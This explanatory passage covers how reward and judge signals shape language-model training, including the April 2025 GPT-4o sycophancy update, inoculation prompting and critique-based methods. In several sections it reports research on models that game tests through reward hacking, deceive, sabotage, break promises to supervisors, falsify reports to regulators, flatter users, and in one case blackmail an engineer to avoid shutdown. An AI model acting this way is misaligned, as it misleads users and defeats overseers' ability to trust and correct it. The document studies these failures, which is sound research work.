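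The drop averages about 0.57 per flagged answer, which is far too large to be ordinary noise. But the distilled model's steady score is weak evidence of how the stricter instruction affects honest answers, because the judge regraded so few of that model's answers. The keyword search can also miss other forms of inflation. In a separate run, the larger model wrote its answers without being told to maximize the score, and the trained model then produced outlines that earned credit without the required content.

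For their final comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini quote the part of the answer that met each content criterion, and checked that the answer contained the quotation. This catches unsupported claims that a criterion was met, but not quoted passages that are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real product can also pass its tests with inflated scores. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern known as sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

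OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update that made the model sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

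For example, suppose an honest answer earns 7 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer earns 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer wins 6.4 to 6.2. At 40%, the flattering answer wins 6.6 to 6.2. A modest change in the weights can therefore switch which answer training reinforces, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

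OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials use thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured the same short-term approval that the update had been trained on. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

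Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

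### Checks during training

The check that needs the fewest resources is to grade answers with a held-out judge, a model from another family that never supplies rewards. Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts and saves the starting model's answers. At each checkpoint, the held-out judge and the training judge grade the same new answers with the same rubric. Using identical answers and rubrics avoids the main weaknesses of the LinkedIn and *Autorubric* comparisons. Because the judges may use their scales differently, the developer should first check whether both judges' scores rose, and only then compare the sizes of the gains.

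Testing on new prompts isn't enough to detect score inflation if the training judge grades the answers. A policy that has learned to sound confident will do so on new prompts too, and the judge will still over-credit it. A judge held out of training will miss any error it shares with the training judge, and shared errors are common even among models from different companies. The held-out judge also stops being independent once the developer uses it to pick checkpoints.

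**Blind human comparisons.** People can catch some errors that AI judges share. At a few checkpoints, raters compare answers from the starting model and the current one, in random order and without model names. If the new answers' true win rate is 55%, 100 comparisons are too few to show it, because the standard error is 5 points. With 400 comparisons, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

Even a sample of that size can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one answer in 200 has a 13% chance of not appearing in 400 answers. Raters also miss mistakes they don't know enough to recognise, and like the users who tried GPT-4o, they may prefer an answer that pleases them now and harms them later. Asking raters directly whether an answer agreed with something false could help with that last problem.

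Mixing unlabelled answers from the start of the run into the current batch and regrading them shows how much of the apparent gain comes from the evaluator becoming more generous. This check matters most with human raters and hosted judges. It can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit the evaluator's preferences, because the old answers predate that learning. A frozen judge could give the old answers exactly the same grades as before even if the new answers' scores were badly inflated.

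The developer should set a stopping rule before training, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once the main score looks good. Wahi's system raises a warning when the score on the training cases goes up and the score on held-out cases doesn't. When training against an AI judge, the second score should come from a judge that isn't used in training.

A single warning may be noise, especially when there are few cases. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi regards this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. In the smaller tests, which had four to eight held-out cases, a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. A sounder rule would be to stop the run when the held-out score has fallen by more than twice its standard error, or has stayed flat for several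 checks while the training score kept rising. The developer would then return to an earlier checkpoint and measure its quality on fresh prompts, because picking the best checkpoint favours those that scored well by chance.

A stopping rule that relies only on measurements will miss any fault they don't detect. Such a rule would probably have let the GPT-4o update through in April 2025, because the automated tests and the user trial both looked good. The rule should therefore also let experienced testers pause a run when an answer seems wrong, even if they can't yet measure the problem.

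## What a single number can say about the reasons behind it

A tester who pauses a run because an answer seems wrong can usually say what the problem is, but a single score doesn't show this. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to each of two answers about getting wine out of a carpet. One gives the right method but mocks the user for spilling the wine. The other is friendly but recommends hot water, which can set the stain.

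The rude answer needs a new tone and the friendly one needs a new method, but a grade of 5 doesn't show which change each answer needs. If the other answers in the group average 3, training makes both answers more likely, including the mockery in the first and the hot water in the second.

### How much information a score carries

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and only if the judge uses all ten numbers equally often. The general formula for the average information in a score is

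$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that get score $i$. Suppose a judge gives 70% of answers an 8, 15% a 7 and 15% a 9. The three terms are 0.36, 0.41 and 0.41, so each score carries about 1.18 bits.

Part of that information is noise. If the judge gives each answer its usual score 90% of the time and a neighbouring score 10% of the time, the randomness accounts for 0.47 bits, leaving only 0.71 bits about the answer.

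Identifying one fault among 20 equally likely ones takes $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, which is more than any score on a ten-point scale can carry. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.66 bits, but the extra bits only make the grade more exact. A developer could use a code in which 4 means "wrong" and 5 means "rude", but the number would then no longer measure quality.

### What many scores can reveal

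Training doesn't depend on one score, though. Ten thousand scores of 0.71 bits each carry up to 7,100 bits, and the pattern across them can show which features the evaluator rewards. Suppose the policy writes four answers about the carpet:

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 2 |

Training favours the correct, polite answer over the wrong, rude one, so the policy becomes more accurate and more polite even though nobody has named either fault. Comparing the rows and columns also shows that correctness and politeness are each worth three points to this judge. One strength of scores is that they also work for qualities that raters recognize but can't put into words.

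It can take many scores to detect how one feature of an answer affects its grade. Suppose half the answers have a feature that raises the score by half a point, and everything else makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 16 scores, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.5, as large as the effect. With 400 scores, it falls to 0.1, which is small enough to make the effect clear.

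All of this depends on variety in the answers. Suppose the policy only ever writes answers that are correct and polite, which score 8, or wrong and rude, which score 2. Let $C$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $P$ be 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a rude one. Then the score is

$$x = 2 + aC + bP$$

and the data show only that $a + b = 6$. Many different evaluators would have produced exactly these scores:

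| What the evaluator rewards | $a$ | $b$ | Score for correct but rude | Score for polite but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only correctness | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Both equally | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Only politeness | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

A million more scores for the same two kinds of answer would fit every row equally well. The policy may learn any of these lessons, and the developer won't find out which one until a user gets a polite but wrong answer.

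If the two features coincide often but not always, the developer can still separate them from scores but needs more of them. A correlation of $\rho$ between the features multiplies the number of scores needed by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 10 for a correlation of 0.95 and about 50 for 0.99. It is more efficient to write some correct but rude answers on purpose and have the evaluator score them, but the developer has to think of the distinction first.

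### Can a scalar express any goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have long argued about the related question of whether one number could express everything a developer wants, even with unlimited data. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis it could, since everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward.

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximizing a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its abilities. A squirrel that seeks food, for instance, needs perception to find nuts, planning to hide them and memory to recover them.

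In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that many tasks involve conflicting objectives, and that the reward should be a vector with a separate number for each. One of their concerns is that a weighted sum can't express every trade-off. Suppose one policy scores 9 for correctness and 1 for politeness, a second scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4.5 on both. No weights make the balanced policy win, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 5.

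That example is a problem only for weighted sums. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores is also a single number, and it favours the balanced policy. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that a scalar fixes the trade-off before training. With a vector, the developer can see what each objective contributed and change the balance later.

Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A scalar reward can represent the goal if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from the standard theory of expected utility:

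- **Completeness.** The person can rank any two outcomes or call them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which of them is better.
- **Continuity.** No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every possible gain.

The remaining condition concerns time. If $t$ is one step of experience, and $A$ and $B$ are two ways in which things could continue, their values $u$ must satisfy

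$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that isn't negative. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. The goal "apologize exactly once" breaks this condition, because an apology is good if there hasn't been one yet and bad afterwards.

An evaluator who scores a finished answer as a whole largely avoids the problem with time, but the other conditions can still fail. For example, the two Llama judges that Tripathi's team tested sometimes violated transitivity. A developer violates continuity if they would accept no chance of advice to mix bleach with ammonia, however much clearer the answers became. In practice, a very large penalty comes close to the same policy.

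The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward function exists over all possible histories, but a policy learns only from the rewards for the histories it produced. If every correct answer in training was also polite, the right reward function and one that rewarded only politeness could have assigned the same numbers.

### The same training, different lessons

Experiments confirm that what a model learns depends on more than the behaviour that training reinforces. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to imitate correct answers to maths questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. They repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed the line after training, the model replied in English,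 but still often in capitals. Training with a line about capitals instead had the reverse effect.

The training answers were the same every time. Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasons that coincide perfectly. They trained a Llama model to predict the ratings of restaurant reviews, from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 2 or lower. The model could therefore do well either by reading the customer's opinion or by checking whether the review mentioned ambiance.

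Ordinary training gave poor results on test reviews where the link between ambiance and higher ratings was reversed. Adding an instruction during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse. Because the prompt already explained the link, training put less pressure on the model to learn it.

The method can be sensitive to exact wording. In another of their experiments, a small Gemma model was trained on maths problems where the user's proposed solution was always correct, and it learned to agree with incorrect solutions too. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

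Both teams used imitation, without rewards. Anthropic provided evidence from reinforcement learning in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks in which it could earn full reward by cheating the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated situations. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated and received the same reward for it, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

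*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment rose only in training runs where the model learned to hack. Models that hacked under a prompt presenting hacking as aligned behaviour ended up with a level of misalignment close to that of models that had never hacked. When synthetic documents were used to convey the same idea instead of the prompt, the model maintained, even in a debate, that hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but this belief didn't prevent misalignment.

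*Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two Qwen models arithmetic puzzles with a test file they could tamper with. The models cheated almost every time when the training prompt pointed to the loophole but almost never once the researchers removed that line, so the cheating had become tied to the prompt.

That result also fits a less flattering explanation. According to the forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, any fixed phrase in the training prompts can make everything the model learns, including good habits, depend on that phrase. The meaning of the phrase would then hardly matter. Irrelevant instructions failed in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. But the line about Spanish did weaken GPT-4.1's habit of using capitals, so the effect wasn't perfectly selective.

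A model can also retain the unwanted lesson without showing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or with written reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

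They found the same thing when they diluted bad data with good. With 20% insecure code in the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. A developer who scored only the ordinary answers would have concluded that the model was well behaved. Even so, the method looks useful, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

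### Doing what the grader rewards

A policy might be honest because its developers want honesty or because it expects the grader to reward honesty, and these two reasons coincide in every answer the grader scores. The developers can't separate this pair by adding counterexamples, because the reward follows the grader's preferences wherever they differ from the developers' wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, couldn't detect reward-seeking from rewards, so they changed the model's beliefs and watched its behaviour.

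They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and papers set in a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they compared how often each copy used comprehensions:

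$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - R(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

Here $R$ is the share of programs with comprehensions. If $R$ is 90% in the first copy and 20% in the second, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and leadership would have a gap of zero.

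Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't have worked, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. Putting the preferences in the prompt was also unreliable, because some models recognized that they were being tested.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

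Højmark's team then studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
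| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents gave leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint became honest when the documents described a grader that wanted honesty, even though they also described leadership as wanting the task finished. The documents didn't make it dishonest in the 87% condition, because it broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents. The gap also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

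*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives a smaller example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. Reasoning about the grader is sometimes, but not always, visible in the text a model writes before it answers. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to earn its reward in 39% to 42%.

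The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The synthetic documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to act on what it read, which *Shallow Beliefs* suggests can happen. A gap of 78 points is much harder to explain away. Still, the study doesn't show how a model would behave after the safety training that normally comes before release.

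Reward-seeking can also occur with more detailed feedback. A policy could learn to satisfy a grader that gave ten numbers or a page of comments. The added detail can help only with reasons that the grader distinguishes.

### Several scores instead of one

An obvious compromise is to score reasons such as correctness and politeness separately. A correct but rude answer might get 8 for correctness and 2 for politeness, and a friendly but incorrect one 2 and 8. A developer can then see which fault to fix.

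If the developer averages the sub-scores, both answers are back at 5 and the policy gains nothing. But with sub-scores, unlike with an overall 5, the developer can give correctness three times the weight of politeness, which puts the rude answer ahead by 6.5 to 3.5. The developer can also set a minimum for correctness that no amount of politeness can make up for.

This works only if the evaluator really judges the qualities separately, and halo gets in the way. Suppose the judge forms a general impression $g$ of an answer and mixes it into every sub-score:

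$$\text{sub-score} = (1 - h) \times \text{deserved score} + h \times g$$

With $g$ at 5 and $h$ at 0.9, the rude answer gets 5.3 for correctness and 4.7 for politeness, while the friendly answer gets 4.7 and 5.3. If the judge gives only whole numbers, all four sub-scores are 5, and scoring the two qualities separately gives the developer no more information than a single score would.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare various models' answers with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the ratings was above 0.93. The researchers call this "factor collapse".

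If 0.93 is treated as an ordinary correlation, ratings on one criterion predict about 86% of the variation in ratings on another. The remaining 14% includes noise as well as real differences between the two criteria. If all ten pairs of criteria had a correlation of 0.93, one general dimension would account for 94% of the variation in the five ratings.

Some of this correlation may not be halo. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4, and a very weak model deserves low ratings on most criteria. The judges were also told that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which links the two by design. The judges are also old by now. Without trusted ratings for each criterion, nobody can tell how much of the correlation is real. But more complete answers are often less concise, so correlations this high across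 most pairs are suspicious.

The sub-scores didn't reliably explain the overall verdict either. They accounted for about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without a reasoning step. Some of DeepSeek's shortfall arose because the researchers couldn't extract a rating from 13% to 17% of its judgements and recorded those as "no preference". Even so, a developer who read DeepSeek's sub-scores as the reasons for its verdicts would usually have been misled.

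Asking about each criterion in a separate call might keep a judge's general impression out of the scores. In Sunkavalli's audit of twelve judges, this halved the halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The stable ranking could reflect real differences between the models or a general impression that the judge forms again in each call.

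To test whether a judge scores each quality separately, a developer can take some good answers, add an insult to one copy of each and a factual error to another, and have the judge score all the versions. The insult should lower politeness and leave correctness unchanged. If it lowers politeness from 8 to 4 and correctness from 8 to 5, most of the drop has carried over to correctness, which the insult didn't affect, and the developer needs a different judge for correctness or a program that checks the facts.

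## Training on written reasons as well as scores

A critique, or written judgement, can identify the hot water as the mistake in the friendly carpet answer: "The tone is good, but hot water can set a wine stain, so use cold." Even a separate score for correctness can't do this. Critiques are difficult to use in training, however, because the training process runs on numbers.

### Three ways to learn from a critique

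One way to train on written feedback is to have the policy revise its answer and then train on the revision. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, added this to GRPO and called the result Critique-GRPO. The policy writes several answers to a maths problem, and a reward system marks each one right or wrong. If all of them are wrong, the policy rereads its own answer alongside a critique and tries again. The method adds a few of these revisions to the group of original answers, taking correct ones first, and then calculates the advantages.

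If the first four attempts fail, they all score 0, and the policy learns nothing from them in ordinary GRPO. Adding one correct revision to the group raises the average reward to 1/5, or 0.2. Critique-GRPO subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the revision has an advantage of 0.8 and each failed attempt has −0.2. Training makes the revision more likely as a reply to the original question, without the critique in the prompt, so that the policy can answer correctly on its first attempt. The method also gives extra weight to words in the revision to which the policy had assigned a low probability. The critique changes which answers the policy writes, but training still uses a numerical score to determine which ones to reinforce.

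A second way is to put the feedback in the prompt. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy reads a piece of feedback and a question, and learns to write the answer that received that feedback. It can learn from bad answers too, because unfavourable feedback precedes them. After training, the developer puts favourable feedback in front of each new question. With perfect training, the policy would write answer $o$ to question $x$ with probability

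$$\pi(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_0(o \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_0(o' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o')}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives feedback $c$ to that answer. Imagine a starting model that recommends cold water 20% of the time and hot water 80% of the time. The evaluator writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the cold-water answers and 5% of the others. With "correct and clear" in the prompt, the policy recommends cold water with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%.

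In a second stage, the policy answers questions with favourable feedback in the prompt. The evaluator writes new feedback on the answers, and the policy trains on these new pairs of answers and feedback. Luo's team call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

The third way turns the critique into rewards for particular words. For *Text2Grad* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reason about an answer, critique it, and list its good and poor phrases. They trained a smaller model to do the same, and used it to supply rewards. Each token gets +1 if it is in a good phrase, −1 if it is in a poor one, and 0 otherwise. In "Blot the stain, then rinse it with hot water", the first three words might get +1 and the last two −1.

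The rewards also affect earlier words, because those words led to the later ones. Leaving out some correction terms, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, \delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the reward for token $k$ and $\gamma\lambda$ is typically about 0.95. A word 20 tokens before the mistake therefore still receives $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the penalty. The policy itself never reads the critique. It gets a number for each word instead of one for the whole answer.

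### Do critiques beat scores?

All three methods at least matched training on scores. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except for AlpacaEval and summaries. The AlpacaEval figure is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and the figure for summaries is overlap with a human summary.

| Method and test | Trained on scores | Trained with critiques |
|---|---|---|
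| Critique-GRPO, eight reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 47.1 |
| Critique-GRPO, the same tests, Qwen3-8B | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, five maths tests | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, three general reasoning tests | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| Text2Grad, programming | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| Text2Grad, AlpacaEval | 32.4 | 34.7 |
| Text2Grad, summaries | 26.2 | 29.1 |

The gain from Critique-GRPO depends heavily on two small tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved nine more of the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 maths contest and two more of the 30 from AIME 2024. These account for 83% of the average gain. On the other six tests, the method was only about one point better with Qwen2.5-7B and about 1.7 points better with Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant and that they ran each test three times, but repeated runs don't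 make up for having so few problems.

The comparison between the feedback-conditional policy and the baseline trained on scores was particularly fair, since GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback and gave the score in the same reply. The policy's lead of 0.3 points amounts to a tie, because changing how often it collected new answers moved its average by 3.4 points. Before the second stage of training, the policy did worse than a model that had only imitated correct answers (28.8% against 30.4% in maths).

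The policy clearly used the feedback, though. On one maths test, it got 68.5% of the problems right with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. GPT-5-nano scored its answers lower than the GRPO policy's, although the two policies were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. Inflated scores for the GRPO policy would produce that pattern, but so would a difference in style unrelated to cheating.

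The most informative comparison in Text2Grad had GPT-4o mark good and poor phrases without first explaining its judgement. The trained model's accuracy on programming fell from 66.1% to 59.2%, below both the starting model's 61.1% and the 62.5% for PPO, the standard algorithm it was compared with. The AlpacaEval result fell to 28.6%. On summaries, this version still beat PPO, by 27.5 to 26.2. Since the model being trained doesn't read the reasoning in either case, the reasoning must help by improving the labels. With reasoning, 84% of the code tokens that the reward model marked as bad matched GPT-4o's own labels, compared with 75% without it.

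None of these studies gave the policy the same judgement in different forms. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did, but it used simulated tasks such as parking a car and putting a lid on a box, not chatbots. The policies learned from a few expert demonstrations and many of mixed quality. A program with hand-written rules labelled every action with a short text saying how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good, and how to correct the movement.

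A small language model then learned to predict the label from the situation and the action. During training, the policy paid a penalty when its own action made the expert's label less likely than the expert's action did:

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{expert's action}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{policy's action})\right)$$

If the label has a probability of 0.5 after the expert's action and 0.1 after the policy's, the penalty is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. (The real loss is an average over the words of the label and over many actions.) The researchers also reduced the same labels to a single number, and to a category for each of the three parts. These are the average success rates over the eight tasks, in percent:

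| Form of the labels | Simple policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| One number | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| Three categories | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Words | 79.2 | 82.6 |

A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in steps. With both kinds of policy, the single number helped little or not at all, and words helped most. That result may depend partly on how the researchers turned the labels into a number.

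The evidence that words beat categories is weaker. With the simple policy, more than half of the lead comes from one task, hammering a nail (99.2% with words against 75.6% with categories), while categories did better at parking and closing the box. When expert and poor demonstrations were mixed, categories also beat words in three of four tests on a sweeping task. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied wording adds noise, which the simple policy handles less well. A set of categories may therefore be enough for a developer with a short list of known faults.

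### Extra facts and extra attempts

A critique can also give away the solution. In a sample that Zhang's team published, GPT-4o works through a geometry problem step by step, names the formula the policy should have used, and states the correct answer, 7/25. A policy that improves after reading this may have learned some mathematics from a stronger model rather than why its own answer was poor.

The team tested shorter kinds of feedback, which help to separate these effects:

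| Feedback on a failed answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| The same, plus the correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Full critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

In the second row, the word "incorrect" gives the policy no more information than a reward of 0, because the policy revises only when every attempt has failed. This version still achieved over 40% of the full gain with both models. Since the critique added no information, that part of the gain must come from the second attempt and the extra weight on unlikely words.

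The correct answer by itself added less than a point. When a trained policy retried questions it had failed four times, it solved about 7% of them after reading "incorrect", about 7% when also given the correct answer, and 55% after a full critique. The critiques helped by explaining where the solution went wrong and how to fix it, but these experiments can't separate the effects of the two explanations because the critiques contained both.

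At least for Qwen3-8B, most of the gain didn't require a stronger teacher. The model averaged 68.1% when it criticized its own answers and 68.3% when GPT-4o wrote the critiques. Although a model can't give itself new knowledge, it can notice something it knew but failed to use the first time.

Most of the improvement appeared only after a change to the training formula. Zhang's team added the parts of their method to Qwen2.5-7B one at a time. Learning from a random revision raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. The weighting applies only to revisions, so it needs critiques, or something like them, to supply unfamiliar answers. But a developer who copied the critiques and left out the weighting would have gained little.

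Training took slightly longer with critiques than without them. Qwen2.5-7B took 245 GPU-hours with critiques and 240 without, and Qwen3-8B took 315 and 296. These figures leave out the cost of GPT-4o's critiques, which average about 680 tokens each. Spending that money on more GRPO would probably not have closed the accuracy gap, because GRPO's accuracy on validation problems stopped rising after about 120 steps, and using eight times as many training problems made almost no difference.

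Longer critiques weren't better either. Asking for more detail raised the average length to about 2,080 tokens, but accuracy fell from 47.1% to 46.0%.

### When the critique is wrong

Yang's team found out how much inaccurate words are worth. They replaced their rule-based labels for the box task with labels from OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with the rules on whether an action was good in only 46% of cases, and on how to correct the movement in 19%. The simple policy's success rate shows the effect:

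| Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Rule-based | 80.4% |
| Rule-based, randomly shuffled | 55.6% |
| From o4-mini | 55.2% |

The labels from o4-mini were fluent and specific, but no more useful than correct labels attached to the wrong actions. Their varied wording caused some of the loss, since using a larger model to predict the labels raised the success rate to 61.6%. With accurate labels in a wordy style, the success rate reached 68.0%. Judging a robot's movements from coordinates is probably harder for a language model than judging prose, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detailed critique is well informed.

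Text2Grad improved its policies even though many of its labels were doubtful. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the reward model labeled bad, and the reward model missed 78% of those that GPT-4o had marked. People who checked samples of the reward model's output rated 82% to 94% of it as accurate, depending on the task. The two measures differ partly because it is debatable where a phrase begins and ends, and partly because it is debatable how many phrases are worth marking. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a word does less harm than giving it the wrong sign, because a reward of 0 only slows learning.

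The damage from a bad critique depends on the method. When a model revises its answer after a critique, a program can compare the new answer with a known result, so a bad critique mostly wastes an attempt. One version of Critique-GRPO instead uses the critic's own verdict to set the reward, so a single mistake can make both the advice and the reward wrong. When Zhang's team swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, training became unstable and accuracy fell. The feedback-conditional policy and Text2Grad have no second check, so the model trains directly on any errors in the critique.

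Even accurate feedback can push a policy too far. GPT-5-nano's feedback often included praise for concise answers. Luo's team found that when this praise was in the prompt, the policy wrote shorter answers, which received more such praise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. Training was unstable until the team removed feedback about length.

A less obvious problem is that a critique can sound right but have little to do with the score. The judge may lean toward a score first and then produce reasons to fit it. Mistral Small, for instance, wrote specific comments on research proposals even though it gave nearly all of them the same score. If the judge writes its reasons first, they can influence the score, but it has already read the answer by then and may already lean toward a score.

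A developer can test whether a critique gives the real reason for a low score by fixing only the fault it cites. If the judge gave the carpet answer a 5 and the critique cited the hot water, the developer changes only "hot" to "cold" and has the judge score the new version in a separate call. If the score stays at 5, the hot water probably wasn't what lowered it. Random variation in the judge's scores can hide the effect of a fix, so the developer needs to test a few dozen answers to reach a conclusion.

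An invented reason can still be useful. If the judge really disliked the answer's length but complained about the hot water, the complaint is still true, and a policy that acts on it will write a better answer. An invented reason does more harm when a developer reads the critiques to learn what the judge rewards, because the developer will look for the wrong bias.

### Training on explanations of the standard

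A critique is about one answer, but developers can also train a model on text that explains why some kinds of behaviour are better than others. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

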